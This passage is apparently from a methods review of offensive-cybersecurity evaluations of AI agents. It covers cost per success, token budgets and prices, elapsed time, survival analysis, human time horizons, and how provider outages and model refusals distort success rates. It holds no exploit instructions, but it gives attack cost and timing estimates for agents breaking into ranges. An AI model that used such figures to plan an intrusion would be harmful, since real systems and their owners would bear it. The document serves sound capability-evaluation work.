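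Telling agents their budget could also favour some models over others. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) asked five agents to predict how much of their budget they would still need, and found only a weak correlation (about 0.35) between an agent's general strength and its skill at this prediction. Because agents can plan around a budget they know, an evaluator who tells them their limit should make separate runs at each budget she wants to report. If she does not tell them, one set of long runs is enough, but the results describe agents that cannot plan in this way.

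### What a success costs

Cost per success is the total cost of all runs, failures included, divided by the number of successes. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposed it for cyber evaluations because a low success rate can look reassuring even when repeated attempts are affordable. On one cryptography task, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On a harder task, which included moving from one machine to another, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or about $965 per success.

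If runs are independent and have the same chance p of success, the expected cost per success is

(average cost of a successful run) + ((1 − p)/p) × (average cost of a failed run)

Successful runs usually cost less than failed ones, because they stop when they reach the goal, while failed runs continue to the limit. On Irregular's harder task, a successful run cost $7.15, less than 1% of the $965 that the attack cost. An evaluator who reported only the cost of successful runs would make the attack seem over a hundred times cheaper than it was.

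The $965 is an average, and an attacker may need to spend much more. An attacker who spends $224 on attempts at the cryptography task still has a 36% chance of getting no successes. The metric also assumes that the attacker can keep trying, so Irregular recommends it for attackers who choose among many targets, not for an operation against one well-defended system.

Cost per success is at least as uncertain as the success rate it depends on. Suppose an evaluator makes ten runs at $10 each and three succeed. The cost per success is $100/3, or $33. The Wilson interval for the success rate is 10.8% to 60.3%. Dividing the fixed $10 cost per run by these limits gives an interval of $17 to $93 for the cost per success.

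In practice, the average cost per run changes with the success rate. If the three successful runs cost $3 each and the seven failures $13 each, the total is still $100. But a lower success rate would mean more of the expensive failures, so the interval for the cost per success widens to between $12 and $111. A bootstrap that resamples whole runs, keeping each result together with its cost, accounts for this link, but with three successes it is unreliable, and some resamples will contain no successes.

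The precision of an estimated cost per success depends largely on the number of successes. If every run costs the same and 30% succeed, an interval of roughly 20% on either side of the estimate requires about 81 successes, or 270 runs. Irregular reports a success rate of 4.16% on its harder task but not the number of runs, so the rate could mean 1 success in 24 runs or 5 in 120. If every run costs the same, the interval for the cost per success would be about $200 to $5,400 in the first case and $430 to $2,200 in the second.

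When no run succeeds, the evaluator cannot calculate a cost per success but can still give a lower bound. After n failed runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the success rate. Dividing the cost of one run by 3/n gives the lower bound, about a third of the total spent. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one the evaluator abandoned after $2. The first result implies that a success costs at least about $3,300 under those conditions, and the second at least about 67 cents.

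Averaging the cost of a success over several tasks can be misleading. Suppose each run costs $10, and a model succeeds in 90% of runs on one task and 10% on another. A success then costs, on average, about $11 on the first task and $100 on the second. Pooling equal numbers of runs from both gives $20 per success, which describes neither task. It is better to report each task separately, or at least to group tasks of similar difficulty.

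### The budget at which successes are cheapest

Cost per success depends on the token budget. With a very small budget, almost every run fails, so the cost of each success includes the cost of many failed runs. Raising the budget lowers the cost per success at first. After some point, the unfinished runs are mostly ones in which the agent has made a fatal mistake or cannot solve the problem. Continuing them adds cost but few successes, so the cost per success rises. AISI and Irregular both observed this U-shaped curve on difficult tasks.

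The following hypothetical example has 100 runs at a price of $0.20 per million tokens. It assumes that each successful run ends halfway between two budgets.

| Token budget | Successes in 100 runs | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2 | $99 | $49.50 | |
| 10 million | 12 | $192 | $16.00 | $9.30 |
| 20 million | 25 | $355 | $14.20 | $12.50 |
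| 30 million | 32 | $498 | $15.60 | $20.40 |
| 50 million | 35 | $764 | $21.80 | $88.70 |

The average cost of a success falls until an additional success costs more than the current average, then rises. Here it is lowest near 20 million tokens.

The curve can be steep at low budgets. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* reports that one agent passed only 1 of 48 runs with a budget of 115,000 output tokens, because it often used up the budget before writing anything. With twice the budget, it passed 32 of 62 runs, and the energy per solved task fell by a factor of at least eight.

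AISI suggests using the lowest point of the curve to choose a budget, which makes sense for estimating what an economical attacker would pay. But in the example, that budget would miss 10 of the 35 successes, so an evaluator who wants to know how much a model can do should use the larger budget and read the cheaper option off the curve. The lowest point of a noisy curve also tends to underestimate the true minimum. With ten runs and three successes, one run that succeeded early by chance could move it a long way.

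### From tokens to dollars

Providers charge different prices for different kinds of token. Output tokens are the ones that the model writes. Input tokens are the ones it reads, and most providers give a large discount on input that they have recently processed and stored, known as cached input. Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2026), in *TraceBench*, a study of agents that analyse sensor data, calculated the cost of a run as

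C = ( (T_input − T_cached) · p_input + T_cached · p_cached + T_output · p_output ) / 10⁶

where each T is a number of tokens and each p a price per million.

Most of the tokens an agent uses are usually cached input, because the harness resends the history at every turn. If each of 100 turns adds 2,000 tokens, the history grows to 200,000 tokens, but the model processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 10 million, tokens in total. All but about 200,000 of these are repeats that the provider may have cached.

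The next table applies the prices that Bendinelli and colleagues used to a hypothetical run with 9 million cached input tokens, 0.8 million uncached input tokens and 0.2 million output tokens.

| Model | Price per million: uncached input, cached input, output | Cost with caching | Cost without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $5, $0.50, $30 | $14.50 | $55.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5, $0.50, $25 | $13.50 | $54.00 |
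| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2, $0.20, $12 | $5.80 | $22.00 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | $0.30, $0.059, $1.20 | $1.01 | $3.18 |

A token budget that counts all kinds of token equally is a poor guide to cost. Every row has the same 10 million tokens, but the cost varies by a factor of more than 50. Two runs with the same model can differ almost fourfold in cost just because one used the cache.

The same number of tokens can also represent different amounts of text or work for different models. Each family of models has its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same log file can be 10,000 tokens for one model and 12,000 for another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the common rule of four characters per token can be off by 20% to 40% for code and structured data, which make up much of what a cyber agent reads. Models also differ in how much they reason before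 acting. Some providers hide most of this reasoning but charge for it as output, so the evaluator has to rely on their count.

One remedy is to convert input tokens into an equivalent number of output tokens by price. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) counts each GPT-5.4 Mini input token as 0.17 of an output token, because input costs $0.75 per million tokens and output costs $4.50. The result tracks spending more closely than a raw total, but it depends on current prices and still does not make tokens from different models equivalent.

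Dollar costs are comparable between models on a given day, but they change whenever a provider changes its prices. Irregular points out that a task that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. An evaluator comparing results from January and December could then mistake a price cut for an improvement in the model's efficiency.

*Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) shows how to document token prices. It gives DeepSeek's rates ($1.32 per million uncached input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens) and the date of the price list (23 September 2026), and states that it ignores discounts for caching and off-peak use. Ignoring these discounts makes the cost figures easy to reproduce but probably higher than the real bill, since agents reread so much of their history.

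Evaluators should report both tokens and dollars. For each run, they can publish the number of uncached input, cached input and output tokens, state whether output includes reasoning, and give the cost with the date and source of the prices. Readers can then recalculate the cost at later prices or under different assumptions about caching. Providers may charge different prices for the same open model, so the report should also name the provider or, if the evaluators used their own hardware, give the hourly cost of the machines.

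### Attack and defence under spending caps

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) compared models at fixed spending limits. Their July study tested attack with a 39-task version of Cybench and defence with Boss of the SOC (BOTS), in which an agent searches a fictional company's security logs to answer 31 questions about two incidents. Each model attempted every task or question three times. Most runs had a cap of $2.10. The agents did not know about the cap, so the researchers could reasonably replay the finished runs with a cap of $0.80.

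| Model | Cybench, $0.80 cap | Cybench, original cap | BOTS, $0.80 cap | BOTS, original cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 73.8% | 77.8% |

The Cybench figures are success rates, and the BOTS figures are shares of the available points. DeepSeek v4 Pro was originally capped at only $0.75 on Cybench, so its unchanged score there is not evidence of how well it could do with a larger budget.

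The four models rank in the same order at both caps on both benchmarks, but the gaps between them change. On Cybench, Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 points from the larger budget (95% interval 10.3 to 29.1), which reduced its distance to GPT-5.5 from 36 points to 20. An earlier version of *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) gives intervals for the paired differences at the higher cap: GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek v4 Flash by 1.7 to 15.4 points, and Flash leads Opus 4.8 by 1.7 to 23.1. The order of these three models at $2.10 is therefore fairly secure on these tasks, but Opus 4.8 was catching up, and the study cannot show which model would lead at $10.

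The type of task matters more to the ranking than the cap does, since Opus 4.8 comes third in attack and first in defence. Spending also has less effect on BOTS. Raising Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score by 0.9 points, with an interval from −4.9 to 6.9. However, this test was unlikely to find much, because Flash lost no points in the replay at $0.80, so none of its runs that earned points had cost more than that. A separate limit of 250 messages also stopped 14 of its 93 runs at the higher cap.

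A dollar cap on BOTS limits paid lookups as well as reasoning. One lookup, which buys historical website registration data, costs $1.29, so a single purchase would exceed the $0.80 cap in the replay and reduce the score for that question to zero. Some of the apparent benefit of a larger budget may therefore come from being able to afford this one tool. Low spending can also reflect memory instead of skill, because BOTS is an old public exercise. Opus 4.8 earned half the points when given only the question and no tools.

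A cap on tool calls affects the models differently from a cap on spending. On Cybench, Flash averaged 145 tool calls per run at about 0.3 cents each, while Opus 4.8 averaged 24 at about 3.4 cents each. Most models gained little beyond about 50 calls, but Flash was still solving new tasks after 800. A limit of 50 calls would therefore hardly affect Opus 4.8, but it would cut short many of Flash's runs and might drop Flash from second place.

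The study's figures for cost per solved task need correcting before they can be compared with those from other evaluations. Kassianik and colleagues divide the total cost by the average number of tasks solved per attempt, but the total appears to cover all three attempts. DeepSeek v4 Pro cost $64.58 in total. If that covered only one pass through the tasks, the average cost per run would be about $1.70, more than twice the model's cap. Dividing by the number of successful runs instead makes the cost per success about a third of the published value.

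| Model and cap on Cybench | Total cost | Published cost per solved task | Cost per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, $0.80 | $30.43 | $1.03 | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.5, $2.10 | $42.47 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, $2.10 | $48.88 | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, $2.10 | $94.58 | $3.18 | $1.06 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro, $0.75 | $64.58 | $3.78 | $1.29 |

Kassianik and colleagues call Flash the most cost-efficient model, but this is true only when Flash is capped at $0.80 and GPT-5.5 at $2.10. With both capped at $2.10, GPT-5.5 is cheaper per success. Raising Flash's cap from $0.80 to $2.10 produced 12 more successes for an extra $18.45. That is $1.54 each, over four times Flash's average cost per success at the lower cap, so the higher cap raised its average.

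GPT-5.6 Sol had an even lower published cost, $0.42 per solved task, but a success rate of only 9.4%. It refused 106 of its 117 runs, and a refusal costs almost nothing. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends using cost per success only to choose among systems that already meet a minimum quality standard, which would have excluded Sol.

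## Measuring time

Defenders have to detect and stop an intrusion before the attacker reaches the goal, so they need to know how long an attack takes as well as what it costs. Help Net Security reported that on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range, the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gave GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours. That is about a third of the median, so it was presumably the fastest of the 12 runs. The fastest time tends to fall as evaluators add runs.

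Even median times are hard to interpret, because a longer time could equally reflect more work or a slower service. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 2.8 times as long as its successor's and cost 2.6 times as much. If OpenAI charges similar prices for the two models, Astra probably did more work per run.

### What elapsed time consists of

The elapsed time of a run, also called wall-clock time, is the time from its start to its end. If the agent does one thing at a time, it has four components:

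T = T_wait + T_inference + T_tool + T_harness

The elapsed time of a run has four components, none of which depends on the agent alone: the time requests spend on the network and in the provider's queue, the time the model takes to compute its responses, the time its commands take to run, and any delay the harness adds.

| Component | What the agent influences | What else determines it |
|---|---|---|
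| Waiting for the provider | Number of requests | Network, load on the service, rate limits |
| Inference | Number of tokens read and written | Hardware and software that run the model |
| Tool execution | Choice of commands | Machine, tool version, stored results, timeouts |
| Harness delay | Number of turns | Pauses, logging, grading |

An evaluator who uses a hosted model usually cannot separate the first two components, because she sees only when a request left and when the response arrived. In the logs from Erdem's 400 runs, for example, requests that Anthropic's overloaded service rejected returned an error after half a second on average, and this time counted as inference latency although the model had probably done nothing. Successful responses took 2.2 to 5.0 seconds. If the provider sends its response token by token, the time until the first token arrives is an upper limit on the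 waiting time, since it also includes the time the model needs to process the prompt.

Inference was a small part of the elapsed time in Erdem's study. The average minutes per run below are estimates based on the length of each model's test period, minus the fixed pauses between runs.

| Model | Median share of inference | Average iterations | Estimated minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.5% | 16.2 | 7 |
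| GPT-4o-mini | 11.3% | 24.0 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.1% | 11.4 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 31.1% | 11.8 | 3 |

If Gemini had computed its responses twice as fast, a typical run would have been only about 2% shorter. A typical Qwen run would have been 16% shorter. Erdem says Qwen spent a larger share of its run time computing responses because its runs were short, which left less time for slow commands. The study also attributes Qwen's short test period partly to running locally, without network delays. But multiplying the shares by the run lengths suggests that Qwen took about five seconds per response, longer than any of the hosted models. This calculation is rough because it combines medians with averages, but it makes local inference an unlikely reason for the short test period.

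Running commands took most of the remaining time. The largest contributor was an attempt to copy a whole database, which the harness stopped after 300 seconds. One such timeout accounts for most of the length of an average Gemini run. If Erdem had set the limit at 60 seconds, the same agent with the same choices would have finished four minutes sooner for every timeout. Differences in elapsed time therefore mainly reflect how quickly the models issued commands and how long the commands they chose took to run.

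### Fifteen to thirty seconds to a first exploit

Erdem reports that all four models achieved their first successful exploit within about 15 to 30 seconds. Claude and Gemini reached it at iteration 4 on average, Qwen at 5.6 and GPT-4o-mini at 6.0. The times in seconds are approximate conversions from these iteration numbers.

Erdem warns against treating the figure as a property of the models, because much of it comes from network delays and the harness. The figure also depends on how simple the target's weaknesses are, and nobody has tested whether it applies to other targets.

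The web scanner that the models used caches what it learns about a target, and the harness did not clear this cache between runs. Only the first run against each of the two servers began with an empty cache, and the other 398 reused stored results. Erdem estimates that this saved 5 to 30 seconds at iteration 4, when Claude and Gemini typically achieved their first exploit. With an empty cache, a time of 15 to 30 seconds could have been 20 to 60. The cache did not change the number of iterations, but it means that the later runs did not start entirely afresh.

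The other reason is that the clock stopped at different events. For the models that began with the web shop, it stopped when the scanner found the weakness. For those that began with the file store, it stopped when they read the password file, typically at iteration 5 or 6. These models had usually listed the files by iteration 3, which was enough to count as an exploit in the study's success rates. If the same rule had applied to the timing, Qwen and GPT-4o-mini would typically have been faster than Claude and Gemini.

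### Making times comparable

Counts of steps, tool calls and tokens don't depend on the speed of a machine, so evaluators should report them alongside minutes. In RangeBench, the large set of generated ranges, differences in the number of tool calls explain nearly all the differences in time between models. Jiang and colleagues published each model's median number of tool calls and median elapsed time at the highest information level, and the ratio of the two is almost the same for every model.

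| Model | Median tool calls | Median minutes | Seconds per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 138 | 44.6 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 145 | 46.8 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 152 | 48.5 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 86 | 27.4 | 19 |

GPT-5.6-Luna finished sooner because it made fewer calls. A reader who saw only the minutes might have concluded that it worked faster.

The results by network size are harder to explain. GPT-5.6-Luna's time per call rose from 16 seconds on the smallest networks to 20 on the largest, while the other models stayed at about 19. Luna may have chosen slower commands in large networks, or its runs may have shared a busier machine. Jiang and colleagues did not record the hardware or the software versions, so no one can check. They present elapsed time only as a measure of how long the interaction took. If another team repeats the benchmark and measures 30 minutes instead of 45, it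 will not know whether its agent or its computer is faster.

An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the machine type, the processor and memory available to each run, and the version of every tool, and by publishing these details. Before each run she should restore the attacking machine as well as the target, which would have removed Erdem's stored scanner results. She should also interleave the models, for instance by running each once in random order before starting the next round, so that busy hours affect every model.

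The harness can record when it sends each request, when the first and last tokens arrive, and when each command starts and ends. Time outside these intervals is harness delay. If an agent runs several commands at once, their durations add up to more than the elapsed time, so the log should keep start and end times as well as durations.

With such a log, the evaluator can also estimate how long a run would have taken at a standard speed:

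T_standard = (output tokens / standard tokens per second) + tool time + harness delay

Generating 200,000 output tokens takes 67 minutes at 50 tokens per second and 33 minutes at 100. Estimating time this way leaves out queueing and the time the model takes to process input. The estimate is useful for comparing how much work agents do, but a defender who wants to know how quickly an attack could happen today needs the real elapsed time.

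### Runs that stop before they succeed

Average times to success usually leave out failed runs. Erdem's times to first exploit cover the 338 runs that exploited something and exclude the other 62. Statisticians call a run that reaches its time limit a censored observation, because the evaluator knows only that success would have taken longer than the limit, if it had come at all.

Suppose that ten runs each have a limit of 60 minutes. Four succeed, after 10, 20, 30 and 50 minutes, and the other six reach the limit without succeeding. The successful runs took 27.5 minutes on average, but this understates the time an attacker would usually need, because only two of the ten runs succeeded that quickly. The median time to success across all ten runs is more than 60 minutes, but its exact value is unknown because fewer than half of them succeeded.

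A survival curve uses all ten runs. It gives the share of runs that have not yet succeeded at each time, and the Kaplan–Meier method estimates it as

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

The product covers every time tᵢ up to t at which a run succeeded, where dᵢ is the number of successes at tᵢ and nᵢ is the number of runs still under way just before tᵢ.

| Minutes | Runs still under way | Successes | Share not yet successful |
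|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 20 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 30 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 50 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 60 | 6 | 0 | 60% |

With one limit for every run, this is just the curve of success rate against token budget turned upside down, with minutes in place of tokens. The area under it up to 60 minutes is the restricted mean, the average time a run lasts when success or the limit ends it:

(10 + 20 + 30 + 50 + 6 × 60) / 10 = 47 minutes

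Its standard error is 6.2 minutes. Restricted means are comparable only if they use the same limit.

The restricted mean also responds correctly when an agent improves. If two of the six failures had succeeded after 55 minutes, the average time of the successful runs would have risen from 27.5 to 36.7 minutes, as if the agent had become slower. The restricted mean would have fallen to 46 minutes.

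Censoring can also happen before the limit. Mathur reports that an infrastructure problem ended one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy early and that the other 11 succeeded. Slower runs are more likely to be interrupted because a fault has more time to occur, so dropping interrupted runs makes an agent look faster than it is.

The Kaplan–Meier method uses the data from an interrupted run up to the moment it stopped. In the example, suppose a fault ended the third run after 25 minutes, before it could succeed at 30. Counting it as a failure gives a success rate of 30% within the hour, and dropping it gives 33%. The survival curve gives 31%, because the method assumes that the interrupted run had the same chance of succeeding as the seven still under way.

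That assumption is badly wrong for agents that give up. If the six unsuccessful runs had all declared themselves finished after 15 minutes, and the evaluator treated them as censored, the formula would give 0.9 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 0 = 0. This would imply that every run succeeds within 50 minutes, when 60% never did. A run that the agent chooses to end should stay in the calculation as unsuccessful until the time limit. This would matter a great deal for Qwen, which ended most of its runs too early.

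Erdem checked whether early endings had distorted the comparison of run lengths. Claude's runs were shorter than Gemini's, but the difference almost disappeared among successful runs, so Erdem attributes it largely to the outage that cut Claude's runs short. GPT-4o-mini's successful runs were still much longer than Claude's. However, most of them continued to the iteration cap after the third exploit, so the time of the third exploit would have been a better measure than run length.

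The same problem affects medians over all runs. In RangeBench's largest networks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median run took 63.7 minutes, despite a one-hour limit. Jiang and colleagues explain that the limit applied only to the agent's execution time, while the published time could include delays at the provider and in the harness. So at least half of the runs included 3.7 minutes or more that didn't count towards the limit. Because the model succeeded in only 31% of all runs on these networks, its median time to success is longer than the limit, and the 63.7-minute median mostly reflects the limit.

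### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Evaluators also describe a task's difficulty by estimating how long a human expert would need to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the human time needed for tasks that the agent completes with a given probability, and it does not measure how fast the agent itself works.

To find a horizon, evaluators fit a curve to the agent's results on tasks of many lengths. A common form is

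ln( p / (1 − p) ) = β · log₂( H / t )

where p is the probability of success, t the human time for the task, H the horizon at 50%, and β the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. Setting p to 80% gives

H₈₀ = H · 2^(−1.39/β)

The 80% horizon is 39% of the 50% horizon if the slope β is 1.03, but less than 1% of it if β is 0.2. A shallow curve also magnifies errors in the success rate. A change from 50% to 62% moves the horizon by a factor of 1.4 if β is 1.03 and by a factor of 5.5 if β is 0.2.

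The median slope of 1.03 comes from *Think Fast* (2026), which measured horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, across many combinations of model and benchmark. Where success hardly depended on the length of the task, the fitted horizon was mostly noise. When the study replaced human time with the number of tokens a reasoning model needed, the median slope fell to 0.64. *Think Fast* takes this as evidence that human time is the better guide to difficulty, but a slope per doubling also depends on how widely each measure varies between tasks.

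AISI's cyber time horizons, published in May 2026, use a success threshold of 80% and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

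The choice of period may explain part of the revision. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and including earlier years would probably show slower growth. A study by the research firm Lyptus involving ten security professionals found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

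AISI also recalculated its February estimate with each model left out in turn and got values between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range shows that no single model determines the trend, but it is not a confidence interval, because it does not account for uncertainty about the human times or about the tasks, only six of which take eight hours or more.

AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. If all the times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. This may be why an earlier estimate and the Lyptus study have similar doubling times but very different horizons. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, recalls finding a doubling time of about five months in June 2025, with a 50% horizon of only six minutes. At that pace, the horizon would have been about 18 minutes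 by February 2026, when the best models in the Lyptus study appeared. Lyptus put those models' horizon at roughly three hours.

A likely reason for the low horizon in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) is that the human times were too short. In the discussion of that work, a reader objected that some of these times came from competitions and were the fastest team's rather than a typical expert's. Peters agreed that this could explain much of the gap between his horizons and METR's for software tasks. He also ran each model only once per task.

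Errors that grow with task length change the estimated doubling time. Suppose that experts judge 15-minute tasks correctly but think that four-hour tasks take eight hours, and that the error grows steadily in between. An agent that progresses from 15-minute to four-hour tasks then appears to have doubled its horizon five times instead of four, and a true doubling time of 5.9 months would be estimated as 4.7 months. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, where such an error would matter most.

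The token limit can bias the trend in the other direction. AISI says that newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones, so a fixed limit holds them back more. A doubling time of 4.7 months means 3.2 doublings over 15 months. If the limit halved the newest model's horizon and left the oldest one's unchanged, the horizon would have doubled 4.2 times without the limit, or once every 3.6 months. AISI accepts this bias because the limit keeps horizons measurable and comparable.

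Lyptus tested the effect of a larger budget by running one model's failed tasks again with 10 million tokens instead of 2 million. The model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Some of this increase may be luck, since only the failed tasks got a second attempt. If every run of a task had the same chance of success regardless of budget, and β were 1.03, the second attempt alone would raise the horizon to about 5.6 hours. Running all the tasks again would separate the effect of the larger budget from that of the second attempt.

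Even with the limit, AISI's tasks have become too easy. The longest takes an expert 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, and Mythos Preview solved all six. Without failures, the data cannot show where a model's success rate begins to fall, so the upper ends of the intervals for these two models are very high. Harder tasks take time to build. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, slightly longer than the doubling time AISI had estimated in February.

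## Outages, refusals, broken tasks and runs that influence each other

A success rate measures an agent's ability only if the failed runs reflect what the agent did. In Erdem's 400-run study, Claude Sonnet 4 completed the attack in 61 of 100 runs, and an outage at Anthropic cut short the other 39. An evaluator can count interrupted runs as failures, drop them or repeat them, and in this study the choice determines whether Claude ranks above or below Gemini. Evaluators face similar choices when a model refuses a task or the task is broken.

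### An outage that looked like refusals

Claude was tested on the night of 26 to 27 March 2026, and 91 of its 1,135 requests (8%) returned a message that Anthropic's servers were overloaded. This is a provider error, a failure of the company's service rather than of the model. The harness retried requests that exceeded Anthropic's rate limit, but it recorded the overload errors as refusals and did not retry them. After a recorded refusal in the first two turns, the harness reminded the model that the test was authorised, but from the third turn on, a recorded refusal ended the run.

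An early draft of the paper therefore reported that Claude refused in 42% of runs, apparently at random. Erdem withdrew the claim after an audit of the logs. All 91 entries contained the same overload message, and a search for typical refusal phrases found none. In one run, Claude had already carried out four steps of the attack when the fifth request failed. Other developers reported the same error at the time.

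The errors came in clusters. After one request failed, the next failed 88% of the time. The draft had interpreted this as a model stuck in refusal. Errors also became more common during the night. Claude's SQL injection attack on the web shop succeeded in 84% of the first 50 runs but 54% of the last 50 (p = 0.002). The other three models showed no such trend.

### A success rate of 61% or 100%

Claude succeeded in all 58 runs without a provider error, but in only 3 of the 42 runs with at least one. These errors also explain the drop in SQL injection success, since every run in which that attack failed contained a provider error.

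| Runs counted | Full successes | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, all runs | 61 of 100 | 61% | 51% to 70% |
| Claude, runs without a provider error | 58 of 58 | 100% | 94% to 100% |
| Gemini, all runs | 85 of 100 | 85% | 77% to 91% |

Leaving out the affected runs reverses the order of Claude and Gemini, putting Claude ahead (Fisher's exact test, p of about 0.001). Claude's lead over GPT-4o-mini grows from 5 to 44 percentage points. But the models ran under different conditions, including different temperatures, so the reversal does not establish that Claude is the better attacker.

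Erdem argues that the outage made Claude's success rate less precise but did not bias it, because the errors had an external cause and did not depend on the model's behaviour. That would be a reason to drop the affected runs, but the 61% counts them as failures. An outage can turn a success into a failure but never a failure into a success. If it cuts short a share a of the runs at random, and none of these succeed, an agent with a true success rate of p has an expected score of

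p × (1 − a)

If an outage cut short 39% of its runs, an agent with a true success rate of 85%, the rate observed for Gemini, would be expected to score 52%. Claude's 61% is therefore a biased estimate of how often it succeeds when the service works.

Erdem also calculates a wider margin of error for Claude by treating the 61 successful runs as the remaining sample. But those runs were selected for succeeding, so their success rate is necessarily 100%. The 58 error-free runs are a better sample because they were selected using the error log, not their results.

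The 61% describes what a user of this harness experienced that night, but its Wilson interval is too narrow because the 39 failures came from one outage and were not independent. A hundred runs in another week might have had no outage.

### Why dropping the affected runs can also mislead

Interruptions affect long runs more often than short ones, which distorts run times. They also distort success rates, because failed runs tend to be longer. In the joint testing exercise, Seah and colleagues found that failed runs averaged 133 messages and successful runs 28. Dropping every interrupted run therefore removes too many failures and makes the agent look better than it is.

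Claude's successful runs took 16 turns on average, while a run that never succeeded could continue to the cap of 25. If each request had independently had an 8% chance of an error, 26% of 16-turn runs would have had no errors, compared with 12% of 25-turn runs. A failing run would therefore have been about half as likely as a successful one to remain in the error-free sample. Adjusting for this lowers the bottom of Claude's interval from 94% to 88%, and the interval then overlaps with Gemini's. The real effect was probably smaller, because the errors were clustered and 58% of all runs had none.

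Without an assumption about the 39 interrupted runs, the data show only that Claude would have succeeded in 61 to 100 of its 100 runs if the service had worked, a range that includes Gemini's 85. The evidence for the reversal is the 58 successes in a row, which make it unlikely that many of the interrupted runs would have failed.

### Retrying a request or repeating a run

The best remedy is for the harness to wait and send the failed request again, so that the model continues from the same point. Because errors cluster, the wait has to grow with each retry. If each retry had an 88% chance of failing, as requests that followed a failure did in Erdem's data, three quick retries would all fail about two-thirds of the time. Ten retries that start with a one-second wait and double it each time cover about 17 minutes.

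The harness should retry a request only when no usable response arrived, because retrying after a refusal or a bad command gives the model a second chance, which can distort the result. Time spent waiting to retry should not count towards the agent's time limit, although the target may change during the wait, for instance by closing an idle connection.

If an outage outlasts the retries, the evaluator has to repeat runs, and the choice of which runs to repeat matters. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its runs, after 20 requests, and fails in the rest, after 100. Each request has a 1% chance of an error that ends the run.

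| Treatment of affected runs | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 41% |
| Drop them | 69% |
| Repeat them until they finish without an error | 69% |
| Repeat them once the service works again | 61% |
| Repeat every run from the outage period, affected or not | 50% |
| Retry the failed request until it succeeds | 50% |

Repeating only the runs affected by an outage restores the sample size but still leaves too many short runs in the sample, because the unaffected runs are disproportionately short. The evaluator should instead use the error log to determine when the outage began and ended, then repeat every run that was under way at any point in that period, including those that succeeded.

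She also needs to write this rule down before seeing the results. Erdem's software automatically deleted and repeated any run in which it identified no phase of the attack, on the assumption that the service had failed completely. It kept runs that it labelled as refusals. A provider error could therefore lead to a repeat or count as a failure, depending on its label. Evaluators should log each error with its original code and keep a separate count of deleted runs.

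Kassianik and colleagues counted provider errors as failures because they wanted to measure the model together with its provider. MiniMax M3 scored 76.5% on Cybench, with six of its 117 runs lost to timeouts and similar faults. Without those six runs, it would have scored about 81%, above GPT-5.6 Luna's 79.5% in its first test. Reporting both rates takes one extra line in a table, and both are useful, the lower one to somebody choosing a service and the higher one to somebody assessing the model.

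### What a refusal measures

A real refusal differs from an outage because the model or the provider's filter is responding to the task. In the same study, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 Cybench runs before using any tools. For this reason, Kassianik and colleagues left the model out of the Cybench chart in an earlier version of the study, but they listed it in the results table with a 0% success rate.

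If the refusals count as failures, the Wilson interval for Fable 5's success rate runs from 0% to 3%. If they count as missing data, there are no observations left and the success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Counting them as failures is right for measuring what an ordinary customer can get the service to do with these prompts, but they should count as missing data when measuring the model's skill, since a model that never starts a task provides no evidence of whether it could finish.

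Dropping refusals is safe only if the model refuses hard and easy tasks equally often. Kassianik and colleagues tested OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models again after the company verified their account, which provides a partial check. In the following table, the rates without refusals are recalculated from the published counts.

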